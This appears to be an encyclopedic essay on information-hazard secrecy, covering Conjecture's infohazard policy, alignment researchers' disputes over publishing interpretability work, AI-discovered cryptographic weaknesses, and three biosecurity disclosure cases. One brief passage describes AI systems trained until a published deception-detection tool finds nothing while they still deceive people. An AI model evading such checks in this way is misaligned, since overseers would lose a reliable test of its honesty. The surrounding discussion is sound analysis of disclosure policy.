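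### The leak arithmetic

Conjecture also used a calculation to explain why it kept secrets from most of its own staff. If each of n people keeps all the company's secrets with probability p, and one person's success doesn't affect another's, the probability that everyone does so is

p^n.

Conjecture worked this out for 30 people. The same formula gives the largest group that would have a reasonable chance of avoiding any leak.

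| Chance that each person keeps the secrets | Chance that all 30 do | Largest group with at least a 90% chance of no leak | Largest group with at least a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 74% | 10 people | 68 people |
| 95% | 21% | 2 people | 13 people |
| 90% | 4% | 1 person | 6 people |

Conjecture concluded that secrets shared with everyone in the company "will leak out". This is too strong for the first row, where the secrets would probably be safe, and Conjecture gave no evidence about which row described its staff. A team of ten will probably keep a secret if each member is 99% reliable (1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 10% chance of a leak), but will probably leak it if each is 90% reliable (1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%).

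This formula, like the one for the unilateralist's curse, assumes that people's mistakes are independent. If instead either everyone kept the secret or nobody did, a group of 30 people who are each 90% reliable would have a 90% chance of keeping it, rather than 4%. A large group could also do worse than the formula predicts if each member feels less responsible or assumes that a friend has already heard. Conjecture noted that secrets become harder to keep as they multiply and as time passes.

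The main benefit of dividing the staff into separate projects is that each leak reveals less. Suppose 30 people work on six secret projects, five on each, and each person has a 95% chance of keeping what they know secret. Leaving aside the coordinator, who knows all six secrets, any particular secret has a 77% chance of staying inside its project (0.95^5), compared with 21% if all 30 people knew it. But the chance that nobody in the company leaks anything is still 21%, unless people become more reliable when they have less to hide.

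The calculation includes only the risk of telling another person, not the possible benefit. A sixth member of Maya's project might leak the method, but might also point out that somebody published it years ago, which would mean that keeping it secret protected little.

### The coordinator's power

Leahy, the chief executive, was also the infohazard coordinator. He had access to every secret and private project, and could overrule a team's decision about whom to include. Conjecture thought that whoever ran the company should know everything it was working on and everything it was deliberately avoiding.

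Conjecture asked employees and interns to sign nondisclosure agreements that repeated the policy, and said it would immediately dismiss anyone who deliberately violated it, including senior leaders. It treated honest mistakes leniently so that people would report them quickly. Leahy would also decide whether a leak was deliberate, and everyone who knew the secret could see how he reached his decision. If Leahy was the suspect, "Gabe" (evidently his co-founder Alfour) would decide, and the company might bring in outside reviewers.

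These safeguards offer some protection, but they would do little for an employee who leaked something because they thought the chief executive was making a dangerous decision. Leahy would judge the case, and the only colleagues who could observe the process were those who already knew the secret and depended on him for their jobs. Conjecture could have avoided this conflict of interest by letting Leahy keep the overview and giving disciplinary cases to someone outside the company.

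A LessWrong reader worried that people with great power over a project tend to slow everything down when they aren't in constant contact with it. The reader thought the coordinator should promise to answer requests very quickly. Otherwise, a project might finish two months late because the coordinator had been too busy to approve the people who could have helped.

Conjecture paid more attention than MIRI had, at least in public, to how secrecy would affect its staff. Most of them were young immigrants who socialized mainly with their coworkers, and much of that socializing was talk about projects. Conjecture treated stress and isolation as security risks as well as personal problems, since an unhappy person is more likely to reveal secrets. It considered never assigning anyone only to secret projects, and adding to a project a trusted friend who would know its outline but not its details,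 but promised neither. Two employees volunteered as confidants, though they lacked the independence that commenters on Taylor's post had recommended. The company also said it would by default avoid hiring people who had difficulty keeping secrets.

Conjecture also addressed Kantrowitz's concern that access to secrets becomes a mark of status. It wrote in the policy that access was no sign of rank, and that a junior engineer might know things a senior one did not. This may have helped, but the person at the top still knew all the secrets.

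### Criticism of Conjecture's openness

In June 2023 two anonymous authors, one of them an AI safety researcher, published a long critique of the company. *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* (2023) described the infohazard policy as a fairly standard way to separate research projects, similar to what hedge funds and classified programs use. The authors allowed that adopting it may have been good, but thought it gave the chief executive too much power. They argued that employees who didn't know what most of the company was doing could not properly judge its strategy, or tell whether their own work was adding to the danger from AI. The authors pointed out that employees have sometimes restrained technology companies, as when Google withdrew from Project Maven, a military contract, after its staff protested. The authors admitted they didn't know how much Conjecture kept from its staff in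 practice.

They also doubted that the policy would last. As far as they knew, Leahy or a majority of the owners could overturn it at any time, and investors might eventually want them to. Leahy had changed his mind about releasing models before. In 2019, as a student, he planned to publish his attempt to reproduce OpenAI's GPT-2, but conversations with OpenAI and Shlegeris helped persuade him to wait. By 2021 he was arguing that releasing large language models would help alignment. Changing one's mind in response to arguments is not a fault, but the objection about control is serious, because Conjecture asked its employees to sign agreements to follow the policy and apparently made no comparable commitment to keep it.

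The critique's most direct complaint about secrecy concerned cognitive emulation, a research program that Conjecture had begun in November 2022. The program aimed to build AI systems of limited power that reason in humanlike ways. Conjecture withheld details of its plan under the infohazard policy, so the authors could not tell whether this very ambitious project was feasible. They suggested that Conjecture publish more technical detail, or show it to a few trusted researchers if there was a specific hazard.

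Conjecture's leaders called the critique a "hit piece". They said they had discussed their strategy in August 2022 with about 15 people who recommended grants and with the team of the FTX Future Fund, a charitable funder, and they considered this a deeper audit than almost any other AI safety organization had been through. They offered to publish the discussions if the other participants agreed, offered to debate anyone about their plans, and proposed a questionnaire that every AI organization would answer publicly. They also accused the critics of relying on confidential material from the August discussions. The critics replied that more than 90% of the critique came from public information and their own impressions, and welcomed the offer to publish past plans.

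The offers were substantial, but the August discussions took place before Conjecture adopted its new program, so they could not settle whether cognitive emulation was promising. Conjecture also complained that the critique did not address its current direction, and the critics answered that little about that direction was public. The critics had the better argument here, because an organization can't reasonably withhold its plan and also fault outsiders for not discussing it.

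The authors, however, withheld their own names and relied on confidential sources for some of their most serious accusations, which concerned how Leahy presented the company to investors and governments. Readers could not check those accusations, just as they could not check Conjecture's research plan.

Several readers defended Conjecture. One wrote that merely having an infohazard document put it "leagues above" OpenAI and Anthropic, and thought its owners' power to overturn the policy deserved further discussion. Another thought the critique was overconfident and praised Conjecture for sharing preliminary findings, which lets others criticize work earlier. The critique had objected to this practice, saying that the company published too much weak research. The policy itself may explain some of that disagreement, because outsiders could judge Conjecture only by the work it considered safe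 to share.

### What became of the policy

In *Conjecture*, a retrospective on the company's first eight months, Leahy, Black and colleagues (2022) reported that the policy was binding on all employees. Many people had praised it, but no other organization had publicly committed to a similar policy, and Conjecture knew of only one that had adopted one privately. Anthropic has described a formal infohazard review for difficult cases but has published less about how it works. Leahy and colleagues also noted that other developers kept releasing more capable AI systems with no sign of slowing down.

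Conjecture also decided to publish its other research faster and with less polish to get more outside criticism. Infohazardous work would stay restricted. This combination was sensible as long as the company classified its projects correctly.

The retrospective did not say how many projects were secret, how many leaks there had been or how many requests to publish had been refused. A reader of the original policy had asked for a progress report after six months, but recognized that it might leak information. Simple totals would have given other organizations some evidence about whether the system worked while revealing very little about how to train a network.

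It is also unclear whether the panel of outsiders ever existed. Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* (2022), an apparently later version on the company's website, still requires a strong majority of trusted outsiders to approve publication, but it omits the four candidates and a promise to write better guidelines for classifying projects after a few months' trial. One passage still refers to a list of "Trusted Sources" above it, but the list is gone. Conjecture may have kept the reviewers' names private or never recruited them. There is no public record of an outside vote on any release.

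In March 2026 Leahy announced that Conjecture was winding down. He became US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that works to prevent human extinction from superintelligent AI. The policy set no expiry date for secrets and did not say who could release them if the company shut down. To publish old work under the policy, a former employee would need the agreement of everyone on the project, including a coordinator who now works elsewhere.

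## Alignment researchers' disputes over what to publish

Conjecture's researchers could ask a coordinator whether to keep an idea secret, but many other alignment researchers have nobody to ask because they work alone, at universities or for organizations without a written policy. Since about 2020 they have argued, mostly on LessWrong, over whether to withhold their own work. The main example has been interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. Researchers who understood a network well enough to correct its goals might also see how to make it more powerful.

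### Kosoy's call for a shared policy

In September 2020 the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy asked her colleagues to agree on what to publish, whom to consult and how to handle dangerous results. ArnoldIT's *Infohazards* (2020), a blog post about her proposal, quotes four considerations she thought a policy should reflect. Some results are worth publishing even if they bring advanced AI closer, because they make a good outcome more likely. Researchers should usually avoid starting work they could never publish, but they sometimes recognize the danger only later. A policy should also cover rare, extreme cases, since those might matter most.

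She also considered timing. In what she called the midgame, no single group is likely to build safe human-level AI by itself, so researchers depend on each other and should publish most results. In the endgame, one group might manage it alone, and the incentives for secrecy become stronger. MIRI's private-by-default rule did not distinguish between stages in this way. But a group has to know which stage it is in to apply the distinction, and researchers disagree widely about that. A group may also overestimate how close it is to success.

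One commenter thought it unwise for alignment researchers to decide what to withhold without input from the machine-learning researchers whose work was at issue. Kosoy replied that the wider AI community was the group she wanted to withhold things from. Her answer is consistent, since consulting people is at odds with keeping a secret from them, but it means that everyone writing the rules would distrust outsiders and probably make many of the same mistakes. Another commenter suggested a more modest first step, a public list of trusted people willing to give confidential advice.

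These disputes did not produce a common policy. When a LessWrong user asked in November 2022 for the best available policy, someone suggested Conjecture's, which gave little guidance on which ideas were dangerous.

### Weighing interpretability research

In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* (2023), Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan weighed whether to publish work in this field, which aims to identify the parts of a neural network and work out what calculation each one performs. They began with the case for openness, arguing that alignment is probably too hard for a few isolated groups, that newcomers can't build on documents they never see, and that researchers take more care over their findings when they expect others to read them.

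Hobbhahn and Chan described three ways interpretability research could help capabilities. A finding might directly suggest a better network, it might inspire someone else to design one, or interpretability tools might help developers test changes faster. They knew of no attempt to make a network more interpretable that had also made it more capable. This reassured them only a little, because they expected the danger of interpretability research to grow in proportion to its usefulness. It might have done little harm so far only because it did not yet work very well.

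Alignment researchers have also warned that if they publish a tool for detecting deception in AI systems, developers may train their systems until the tool finds nothing. The systems might still deceive people in ways the tool misses, and researchers would have lost a test. Keeping some tests private therefore makes sense even for someone who isn't worried that publishing will speed up AI capabilities.

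Hobbhahn and Chan recommended "differential publishing", in which the audience depends on the risk. A researcher can send a draft to a few trusted people, post it on LessWrong, put it on a public preprint server or submit it to a conference. They thought a basic insight into how networks work might need to stay within the smallest group, while another example of a known phenomenon could safely be shared with everyone. This approach is difficult to apply because a few findings probably account for most of the effect, good or bad. A record of harmless publications is therefore weak evidence that the next one will be harmless, and a researcher has to guess which findings are the exceptions.

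Alignment researchers have disagreed sharply over what to publish. Neel Nanda thought that research too harmful to publish was mostly not worth doing, and that worrying about remote effects on capabilities would paralyze people. Stephen Casper also preferred to avoid such research, and thought that anyone who did it should have no financial stake in the results. Another researcher, Lucius (evidently Lucius Bushnaq), expected alignment to require enough understanding to write a program as good as GPT-2 by hand. He thought such understanding would probably reveal ways to greatly improve AI, and wanted researchers to set up confidentiality agreements before they needed them. Nate Soares favored a large interpretability community that shared its research freely among members but not with outsiders.

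### Did published safety work improve capabilities?

The best-documented case began with Anthropic's research on induction heads. These are parts of a language model that find an earlier passage resembling the current one and predict that the text will continue the same way. The LessWrong post *Interpretability externalities case study* points out that two papers on new model designs drew on this research.

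The earlier paper, H3, came out in December 2022. Most language models use a mechanism called attention, for which the amount of computation grows with the square of the text's length. H3 replaced most of it with a method whose computation grows with n log n, where n is the text's length. When a text grows from 1,000 words to 100,000, attention needs 10,000 times as much computation, while the H3 method needs about 167 times as much. The later paper, Hyena, built on H3 and also credited the work on induction heads.

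Published interpretability research inspired people trying to improve capabilities, but it is less clear whether it succeeded in improving them. A commenter who was evidently Chan said that H3 was one reason for the post with Hobbhahn, but that no such design had contributed to the best models or kept its advantage as models grew. Chan didn't think this made publication safe, because so few new designs last that each failure tells researchers little, and one success could have a very large effect.

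*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay on a Stanford University website, offers stronger evidence that understanding networks helps people improve them. It attributes many fundamental improvements to the field's sustained study of attention. However, it says that some of this study may have been informal and guided by intuition, unlike the structured work typical of interpretability research. The essay therefore shows that the worry is plausible, but not that publishing safety research has done much damage.

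Clear benefits to alignment were also scarce. One critic in the H3 discussion knew of only one new alignment method from interpretability, a way of steering a model by adding to its internal signals. Someone else named a similar method, partly inspired by research on a network that played the board game Othello. The critic noted that capabilities papers using interpretability far outnumbered alignment papers, and concluded that the field was doing net harm. But paper counts are a poor measure of harm, because most papers of both kinds led to little.

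The critic suggested studying only directly relevant questions, such as what a model values, so that any result would mainly help alignment. This might reduce the danger, but as another commenter replied, broad research can turn up problems nobody knew to look for, and narrow research would probably miss them.

### Leake's plea for silence

Tamsin Leake reached a much stricter conclusion in *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI* (2024). Leake argued that almost any published idea will help capabilities more than alignment, because improving capabilities is easier and has far more people and money behind it. In Leake's view, alignment researchers need to succeed before anyone builds a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people), but not as fast as possible. Leake therefore argued that they should share ideas only in private with trusted colleagues. Leake admitted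 that nobody had built the infrastructure for this, and advised researchers to keep their ideas to themselves in the meantime or, if they found that difficult, to stop thinking about AI and take up something else, such as a video game.

Leake rejected the excuse that an idea is already public, since publishing it again may still draw more attention to it. Leake also rejected the excuse that one researcher's effect would be tiny, because many tiny effects add up. Both replies are reasonable, but the benefits of publishing also add up.

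Leake's case depends on the claim that almost nothing helps alignment more than capabilities, and the main support for that claim is that capabilities researchers far outnumber alignment researchers. A commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post used the same imbalance to argue for publishing. The commenter argued that because so few people work on interpretability, a good paper can speed up that field considerably while having little effect on the much larger capabilities field. The number of researchers can't settle the question, because the effect of publishing also depends on what each side already knows.

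Suppose that publishing a finding is worth A to alignment, and that it does harm C by speeding up capabilities, unless the leading laboratories already have it. If q is the chance that they do, the expected value of publishing is

A − (1 − q)C.

If the harm of giving laboratories a new idea would be four times the benefit of publishing it, publishing is worthwhile only when the probability that they already have the idea is above 75%. Researchers will estimate a lower probability, and be more cautious, if they think a small group is likely to find things the laboratories lack than if they think the laboratories are usually ahead. The case for publishing is stronger when a laboratory has the idea but keeps it private, because outside researchers still need it and the laboratory gains nothing new.

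### Christiano on sharing what models can do

Paul Christiano thought the laboratories were usually ahead, at least in knowing what language models can do. His *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023) defended publishing the tasks used to test AI systems, the results, and descriptions of what the systems do well or badly. He wrote it at the request of ARC Evals (now METR), a group that tests models for dangerous abilities. At about the same time, ARC Evals published a description of its tests on GPT-4 and Claude but left out the transcripts and the details of the agents it had used (language models set up to carry out tasks in many steps). Christiano thought the group should eventually share much more.

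One alignment researcher favored publishing the results of tests of language models' abilities. He argued that developers who underestimate their own systems may take too few precautions, and he expected governments to react mainly to what AI could visibly do. In his view, people who work with language models every day already have a good sense of their abilities, so publishing the results mostly informs everyone else. In what he called a wild guess, he put the benefits at five to ten times the harm from faster progress.

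Christiano's estimate of the harm was so low partly because faster progress now may mean slower progress later. If developers make the easy improvements to agents early, fewer remain for when AI becomes dangerous. He guessed that speeding AI up by one day in this way would slow it by half a day later, and that a day later was worth about two days now for technical safety research, so the loss and gain would cancel (0.5 × 2 = 1). But he considered a later slowdown of anywhere from 0 to 0.9 days plausible, which with the same weighting gives a result between a loss of one day and a gain of 0.8 days. He thought later time was worth even more for policy, which improves the result unless there is no later slowdown at all.

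Nobody can check most of these numbers. Christiano had also helped start ARC Evals, though he said he had supported it because he already believed such information was valuable. His best evidence was that within two months of GPT-3's release, several people independently discovered that the model did better if it reasoned step by step. People at OpenAI had discussed the idea even earlier. Keeping quiet about an idea like that would have delayed it very little. This is less reassuring about interpretability, where a finding may take years of specialized work and other people may not stumble on it.

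### What readers contribute

People who disagree about secrecy often also disagree about how research progresses. If one brilliant insight will solve interpretability, a small group might find it in private. A LessWrong user called 1a3orn argued that interpretability also consists of tools, which improve because thousands of people use them, complain about them and fix small things. 1a3orn was unusually explicit for this debate about the tradeoff they would accept for openness. In five years, they would rather have capabilities six months further ahead and good tools that everyone uses to look inside their models than have neither.

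James Payor, another participant, thought researchers overestimated the benefits of publishing. He admired Anthropic's work on the internal circuits of language models but expected that publishing it had been harmful, and he gave Hyena as an example. He preferred invitation-only workshops. When someone asked how researchers could share work privately across organizations, he said he mostly meant keeping it within one research group and had no better answer for people working independently. A norm of secrecy would isolate independent researchers the most, and they already have the fewest colleagues to catch their mistakes.

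A mathematician at the University of Melbourne argued that recruiting academics to work on interpretability might leave the world better off, even though it would require letting them publish. Academics will publish something anyway, the mathematician reasoned, and if they aren't working on interpretability, they may well be working on capabilities.

### Individual self-censorship

The satirically titled *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines* (2023) argues in earnest against what its author calls "individual withdrawal", in which people who worry about AI avoid working in the field or publishing for fear of hastening dangerous systems. A law could slow the whole industry, and an agreement between companies could slow those that worry about the risk. Individual withdrawal removes only the people who are worried, so the industry continues with fewer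 of them and less alignment research to draw on.

The author also argued that nobody can work out how to align a general intelligence without learning something about how to build one, so researchers who avoid everything relevant to capabilities will also avoid the most promising alignment work. Bushnaq started from much the same premise but concluded that researchers would need more secrecy. Their disagreement seems partly about who would use the results. The author thought it likely that very cautious people would build the first human-level AI, while Leake expected OpenAI to use any insight it received to hurry toward disaster.

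One alignment researcher disliked the essay's mocking tone but took its argument seriously, and defended withholding ideas case by case. The researcher argued that people will necessarily discover any true and important idea while building human-level AI, so one could think about it privately and discuss it openly once someone else had published it. This is sensible if the idea isn't useful to alignment researchers in the meantime, but otherwise waiting also delays the benefit. The researcher made such decisions all the time, found them "super annoying and stressful", and expected never to learn which ones had been right.

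There seems to be no survey of how many alignment researchers censor themselves or how often. Nanda frequently saw newcomers without mentors become very anxious about publishing, although a first project is unlikely to produce a real advance of any kind. A commenter thought LessWrong rewarded people for excessive caution about capabilities. These are impressions, and they are least likely to include the people who stay quietest. In an anonymous survey, researchers could report how many ideas they had withheld and how many of those later appeared in someone else's paper, while revealing very little about the ideas themselves.

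Alignment researchers continued to publish openly. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) set out a public research agenda. Its many contributors, including Nanda, Casper and Bushnaq, worked at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, universities and independent research groups. A list of unsolved problems is less sensitive than a solution, so Bushnaq could co-author it without giving up his earlier concerns.

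### Commercial secrets and hazards

By 2026 some researchers were worried about a different kind of secrecy. Daniel Tan (2026), in *Notes*, suggested that laboratories probably have an "internal warehouse" of alignment science that they can never publish, because it would reveal how they train their models after the initial stage. He thought this might explain why a recent Anthropic post on shaping its model Claude's motivations contained so little detail. He offered no direct evidence in his note, which is only a few sentences long, but the suggestion is plausible because the methods that make a model behave well often also make it useful to customers.

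Commercial secrecy protects a company from its competitors, while hazard-based secrecy protects the public, so they differ in who should see a finding and when the secrecy should end.

| | Commercial secrecy | Hazard-based secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Harm feared | The company loses an advantage | People outside the company get hurt |
| Sharing with a careful competitor | Defeats the purpose | May reduce the danger |
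| Reason to stop | Competitors have the finding, or it no longer has commercial value | A safeguard exists, or secrecy no longer prevents harm |

If a training method makes AI more powerful, a company can sincerely think it dangerous and also profit from keeping it private. Outsiders can learn something about the company's motive from whether it will show the method to another laboratory's safety team under a confidentiality agreement. A refusal wouldn't prove that the motive was commercial, since every extra reader makes a leak more likely, but the company should at least be able to explain its refusal.

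A commenter on the LessWrong post *some important insights about how to solve alignment will be dual use* suggested calling dangerous findings "trade secrets" so that people who find the idea of information hazards absurd would take them seriously. The name might persuade an engineer to keep quiet, but it would also make it harder to ask whether the danger was real, because nobody expects a company to justify a trade secret to the public.

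### The cryptographic findings of 2026

A recent case in cryptography involves a much more specific hazard than anything in the interpretability debate. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* openly described two attacks that its researchers had found with an AI model. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and the other worked against a reduced version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

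The companies treated later findings differently. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They said the public faced no immediate threat, but urged everyone to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer standards meant to resist quantum computers. They planned to move their own systems by the first half of 2027.

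The announcement itself carried some risk because it told attackers that there were weaknesses to find, which Bostrom calls an idea hazard. The companies also narrowed the search by saying that the weaknesses did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards. But defenders needed the same information to know which systems to replace, and they could replace them without knowing how the attack worked. Alignment researchers seldom have this option, because an insight that makes AI more powerful has no equivalent fix that would make it safe to publish a year later.

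The day before the announcement, Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, supported careful disclosure but argued against slowing the research (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She wrote that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a handful of laboratories. The article disclosed that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products. Kosoy, Nanda and Casper had advised researchers to avoid most work they couldn't safely publish. Goldwasser's advice suits cryptography better, because defenders benefit from finding a weakness first even if they keep the details private.

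Both companies have commercial reasons to be discreet about unreleased models, but the hazard here is easy to believe. The weaknesses could help criminals or hostile governments, and the companies shared them with the authorities. The danger of publishing the exact dates of discovery is less clear. The dates might help an attacker estimate how capable a model needs to be to find the same weaknesses, but they would also let outsiders check the companies' statement that they reported the problem promptly.

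Outsiders can't yet check the findings either. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green wrote that a complete attack like the one on HAWK is easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the secret keys. For a subtler result, such as a faster attack on AES, experts may still need to confirm that a computer-checked proof establishes the right claim.

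In late November, Green and other prominent cryptographers formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group to advise people on how to disclose such weaknesses. Wheatley (2026), in *Cryptography researchers form new group amid rising speculation*, reported that rumors about secret breakthroughs at AI laboratories were already spreading, and that one member of the group called some exaggerated and others wrong. The group is independent of Anthropic and has the expertise to review restricted findings in confidence, much as Kosoy's commenter had wanted trusted advisers to do for alignment. In their statement, Anthropic and OpenAI mentioned consulting the government but not the group.

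## Three biological cases studied by the Future of Humanity Institute

Biologists have argued over dangerous publications for longer than alignment researchers have, and in one case other laboratories later tested whether the danger was real. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) examines that case and two others. Four of the five authors worked at FHI, and the fifth, Gigi Gronvall, worked at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. FHI made none of the three discoveries and was studying decisions that other scientists, journals and governments had made.

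The paper uses Bostrom's definition of an information hazard. Its main criticism is that biosecurity rules focus on physical materials, such as virus samples, although information is increasingly the greater concern.

### Mousepox and bird flu

In 2001, Australian researchers looking for a way to control mouse populations published a paper on a modified mousepox virus that killed mice vaccinated against the ordinary virus. Mousepox is related to smallpox, which killed about 30% of the people it infected before it was eradicated. Readers worried that someone might bring back smallpox in a form the vaccine might not protect against.

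The Australian government decided that publishing was safer, largely because another group might otherwise make a similar change to a contagious virus without realizing what it could do. Critics thought that information about manipulating smallpox could only endanger people. A second group at the same institution argued that the result had been predictable, so nobody should have done the experiment. If experts could predict the result, a capable attacker could too, so the paper revealed less than its critics feared and other scientists had less need of its warning.

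Some experts credited the paper's publication with prompting work on smallpox drugs, because the paper suggested that a vaccine alone would not be enough.

Lewis and colleagues also mention stories of researchers who got a surprising and possibly dangerous result, threw out their virus stocks and never published. If the stories are true, the famous controversies are an unrepresentative sample of such results.

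The second case began in September 2011, when the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his team had made H5N1 bird flu contagious in a laboratory mammal. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who has laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, reached the same general conclusion with a different experiment. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended against publishing their papers. Flu researchers paused this kind of work while governments and the World Health Organization debated what to do. The board later reconsidered, and both papers came out in full.

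Supporters of the research said that people monitoring wild flu strains needed to know which genetic changes to look for. H5N1 had killed 454 of the 860 people with confirmed infections since 2003, or about 53%, although the paper gives the rate as 58%. The true rate may be lower, since people with mild infections are less likely to be tested, but the 1918 flu killed at least 50 million people with a fatality rate of only about 2.5%. Opponents replied that the researchers were creating a danger that might never have arisen, and that publishing the altered sequences would make a harmful strain much easier to produce.

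Lewis and colleagues describe this as a dilemma in which nature is one of the "bad actors". Publishing helps people who want to misuse the virus, while withholding leaves the world less prepared for a natural outbreak. They consider the argument largely unresolved.

The board also considered the papers too late to keep the matter quiet, because the experiments were finished and Fouchier had already described his in public. The dispute drew attention to the information, as the ban on Roko's basilisk had. Scientists who want notoriety or citations may even benefit from such disputes.

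### Who withheld the toxin sequence

Botulinum toxin, which bacteria produce, is the most poisonous substance known. It causes paralysis by blocking signals from the nerves. Scientists had identified seven types, A to G, the last in 1970. The US government stockpiled antitoxins against all seven in case of a terrorist attack.

In October 2013 Stephen Arnon and his colleagues at the California Department of Public Health reported an eighth type of botulinum toxin, which they called type H. They found it in a sample from a baby with botulism, who survived. The bacterium in the sample made both type B toxin and the new toxin, which the available antitoxins did not neutralize in their tests. The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published two papers on the discovery. It normally required authors to put gene sequences in a public database, but it let Arnon's team withhold the new toxin's sequence.

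The scientists planned to keep the sequence secret until someone developed an antidote, according to Scientific American. A deputy director in their department suggested that even partial publication would speed up work on the antidote, which would need many partners. The journal's editors felt obliged to alert other scientists promptly and planned to add the sequence later. The journalist Helen Branswell reported that Fouchier, who had been on the other side of such a dispute, asked ("Why rush now?") why they couldn't have waited for the antitoxin before publishing anything.

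He had a point, because the papers revealed a poison that had no treatment, which could interest an attacker, but left out much of what other scientists needed to work on a treatment. But publishing nothing would have left doctors unaware of the new toxin.

The journal wrongly said in an editorial that a committee representing several branches of the US government had reviewed and approved the submissions, and the California department wrongly told reporters that it had withheld the sequence at the request of federal agencies. Korch (2014), in *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin*, wrote on behalf of the US health department that the government had not seen the manuscripts, had no authority to approve them and had not recommended withholding anything. The California department retracted its statement.

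The most detailed account is NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin?* (2014), which drew on internal emails obtained under California's public records law. Leaving out the sequence was Arnon's own idea. Federal officials had encouraged him to publish his findings, which may explain some of the confusion. When a newspaper quoted him as saying that the government had given clear recommendations about the risks of publishing the sequence, he called the quote "bogus" and asked the editors to correct anyone who believed it.

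He had also encouraged the editors to write an editorial supporting the omission. Anyone could request the sequence under the public records law, and he thought the journal's support would be valuable if a request led to a legal dispute. His team deleted emails that might contain sensitive information and kept the sequence off its hard drives in case of hackers.

One research team had proposed the secrecy and the editors of one journal had agreed to it, but for about six months the journal's readers had reason to think that the government had weighed the danger and approved it. An outside reviewer had advised the editors against it, writing that the paper would have little value for medicine or biodefense without the sequence. The reviewer thought the sequence was too dangerous to release immediately and, like Fouchier, proposed waiting, in this case a year or two, and then publishing everything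 once there was a countermeasure.

### How long other laboratories waited

Arnon withheld the bacterial strain as well as the sequence. Government scientists most wanted the strain, because with it they could test whether the stockpiled antitoxin worked. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) first asked for it in 2011. In May 2012 Arnon met officials from the CDC, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the Defense Department and the FBI, and an Army scientist who attended recalled that everyone from the government asked for the strain. That September an NIH biodefense official wrote to Arnon that he would "simply declare defeat" if the unproductive conversations continued. The CDC received the strain in January 2014.

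University laboratories could not get the sequence either. Andreas Rummel, a toxin researcher in Hannover, asked for it repeatedly. He said Arnon told him to search Google for Iran and botulinum toxin, evidently to suggest that Iranian scientists might use the sequence to make a weapon. Rummel doubted that anyone could do that with the sequence alone. He told NPR that even part of it would have improved diagnosis, because without it laboratories could not identify patients poisoned by the new toxin. The journal's editors later said they had never meant to keep reputable scientists from getting the material and had expected Arnon to share it.

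Eric Johnson of the University of Wisconsin, who had studied botulinum toxin for 30 years, was also refused. He wrote a letter to the journal questioning whether the toxin was a new type. He argued that because the bacterium made two toxins, it was extremely difficult to tell which one was killing the mice. It was also unclear whether Arnon's team had checked that its antitoxins were effective. Johnson thought the published results looked more like a hybrid of two known types. The California department chose not to reply.

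Johnson turned out to be right about the hybrid. NPR (2014) reported in December that the existing antitoxin had protected mice in CDC experiments. Robert Tauxe of the CDC explained that the part of the toxin that damages nerve cells resembled that of type F, but the part the immune system mainly recognizes was very similar to that of type A. Antibodies against type A could therefore stop the hybrid.

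The full study, by scientists at the CDC and the University of Wisconsin, including Johnson, appeared in June 2015. They found that the licensed antitoxin in the national stockpile, which covers all seven types, worked in both mice and lab-grown nerve cells. Susan Maslanka, who led the study, told CIDRAP, an infectious-disease news service at the University of Minnesota, that the California team had used an older military antitoxin that may have been less potent. She called this a guess, but it is close to the problem Johnson had raised in his letter.

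By then, scientists at the Food and Drug Administration had already published the sequence. They did so in December 2014, knowing from the CDC's preliminary results that type A antitoxin worked. According to Paul Keim, a geneticist who wrote a commentary on the new study, someone had to determine the sequence again before other researchers could use it.

The mistake therefore stood for about 14 months after the original papers, or 20 months counting to the full study. Much of this delay was avoidable. The CDC had an answer within 11 months of receiving the strain. If Arnon had sent the strain when the agency first asked, and the tests had taken equally long, the CDC would have known by the end of 2012 that the antitoxin worked. That would have removed the main argument for withholding the sequence before anyone made it, and the original papers might never have claimed that the toxin was untreatable.

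The case also shows that outside readers can sometimes spot a likely error from the published methods alone. Johnson identified the weak points without seeing the sequence or the strain, but he couldn't test his suspicion, and the people who could have helped him had no obligation to do so.

### Whether withholding was reasonable

In 2013 Arnon's team had good reason to be careful because, as far as they knew, they had found an extremely lethal poison with no treatment. Even the reviewer who opposed the redaction agreed that the danger of misuse outweighed the benefit of immediate release. The decision was reasonable even though the antitoxin was eventually found to work, and the new study still recommended more research to characterize the toxin's risks.

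Keeping the strain from the CDC is much harder to defend. The agency already handled dangerous pathogens, and sending it a sample would not have published anything a terrorist could use. If the toxin was as dangerous as Arnon believed, the government urgently needed to know whether its antitoxin worked. An Army scientist who described himself as Arnon's friend respected his conviction but wished the government had received the material at least two years earlier.

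The condition for ending the secrecy was also badly chosen. The journal would release the sequence once an antitoxin existed, but researchers needed the strain or the sequence to develop and test one. The condition had probably been met before the papers came out, because an effective antitoxin was already available, but nobody could find this out without access to the material.

Lewis and colleagues conclude that wider disclosure might have brought more benefit than risk. They reason that the worst plausible outcome was a new terror weapon rather than a global catastrophe, since even state weapons programs had struggled to distribute lethal toxins widely. This reasoning is convincing, although they wrote after the CDC had reported that the toxin was treatable. They also treat access to the toxin and access to the sequence as one question. Arnon could have kept the sequence out of the journal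 and still sent the strain to the CDC in 2011, which would have avoided most of the harm they describe.

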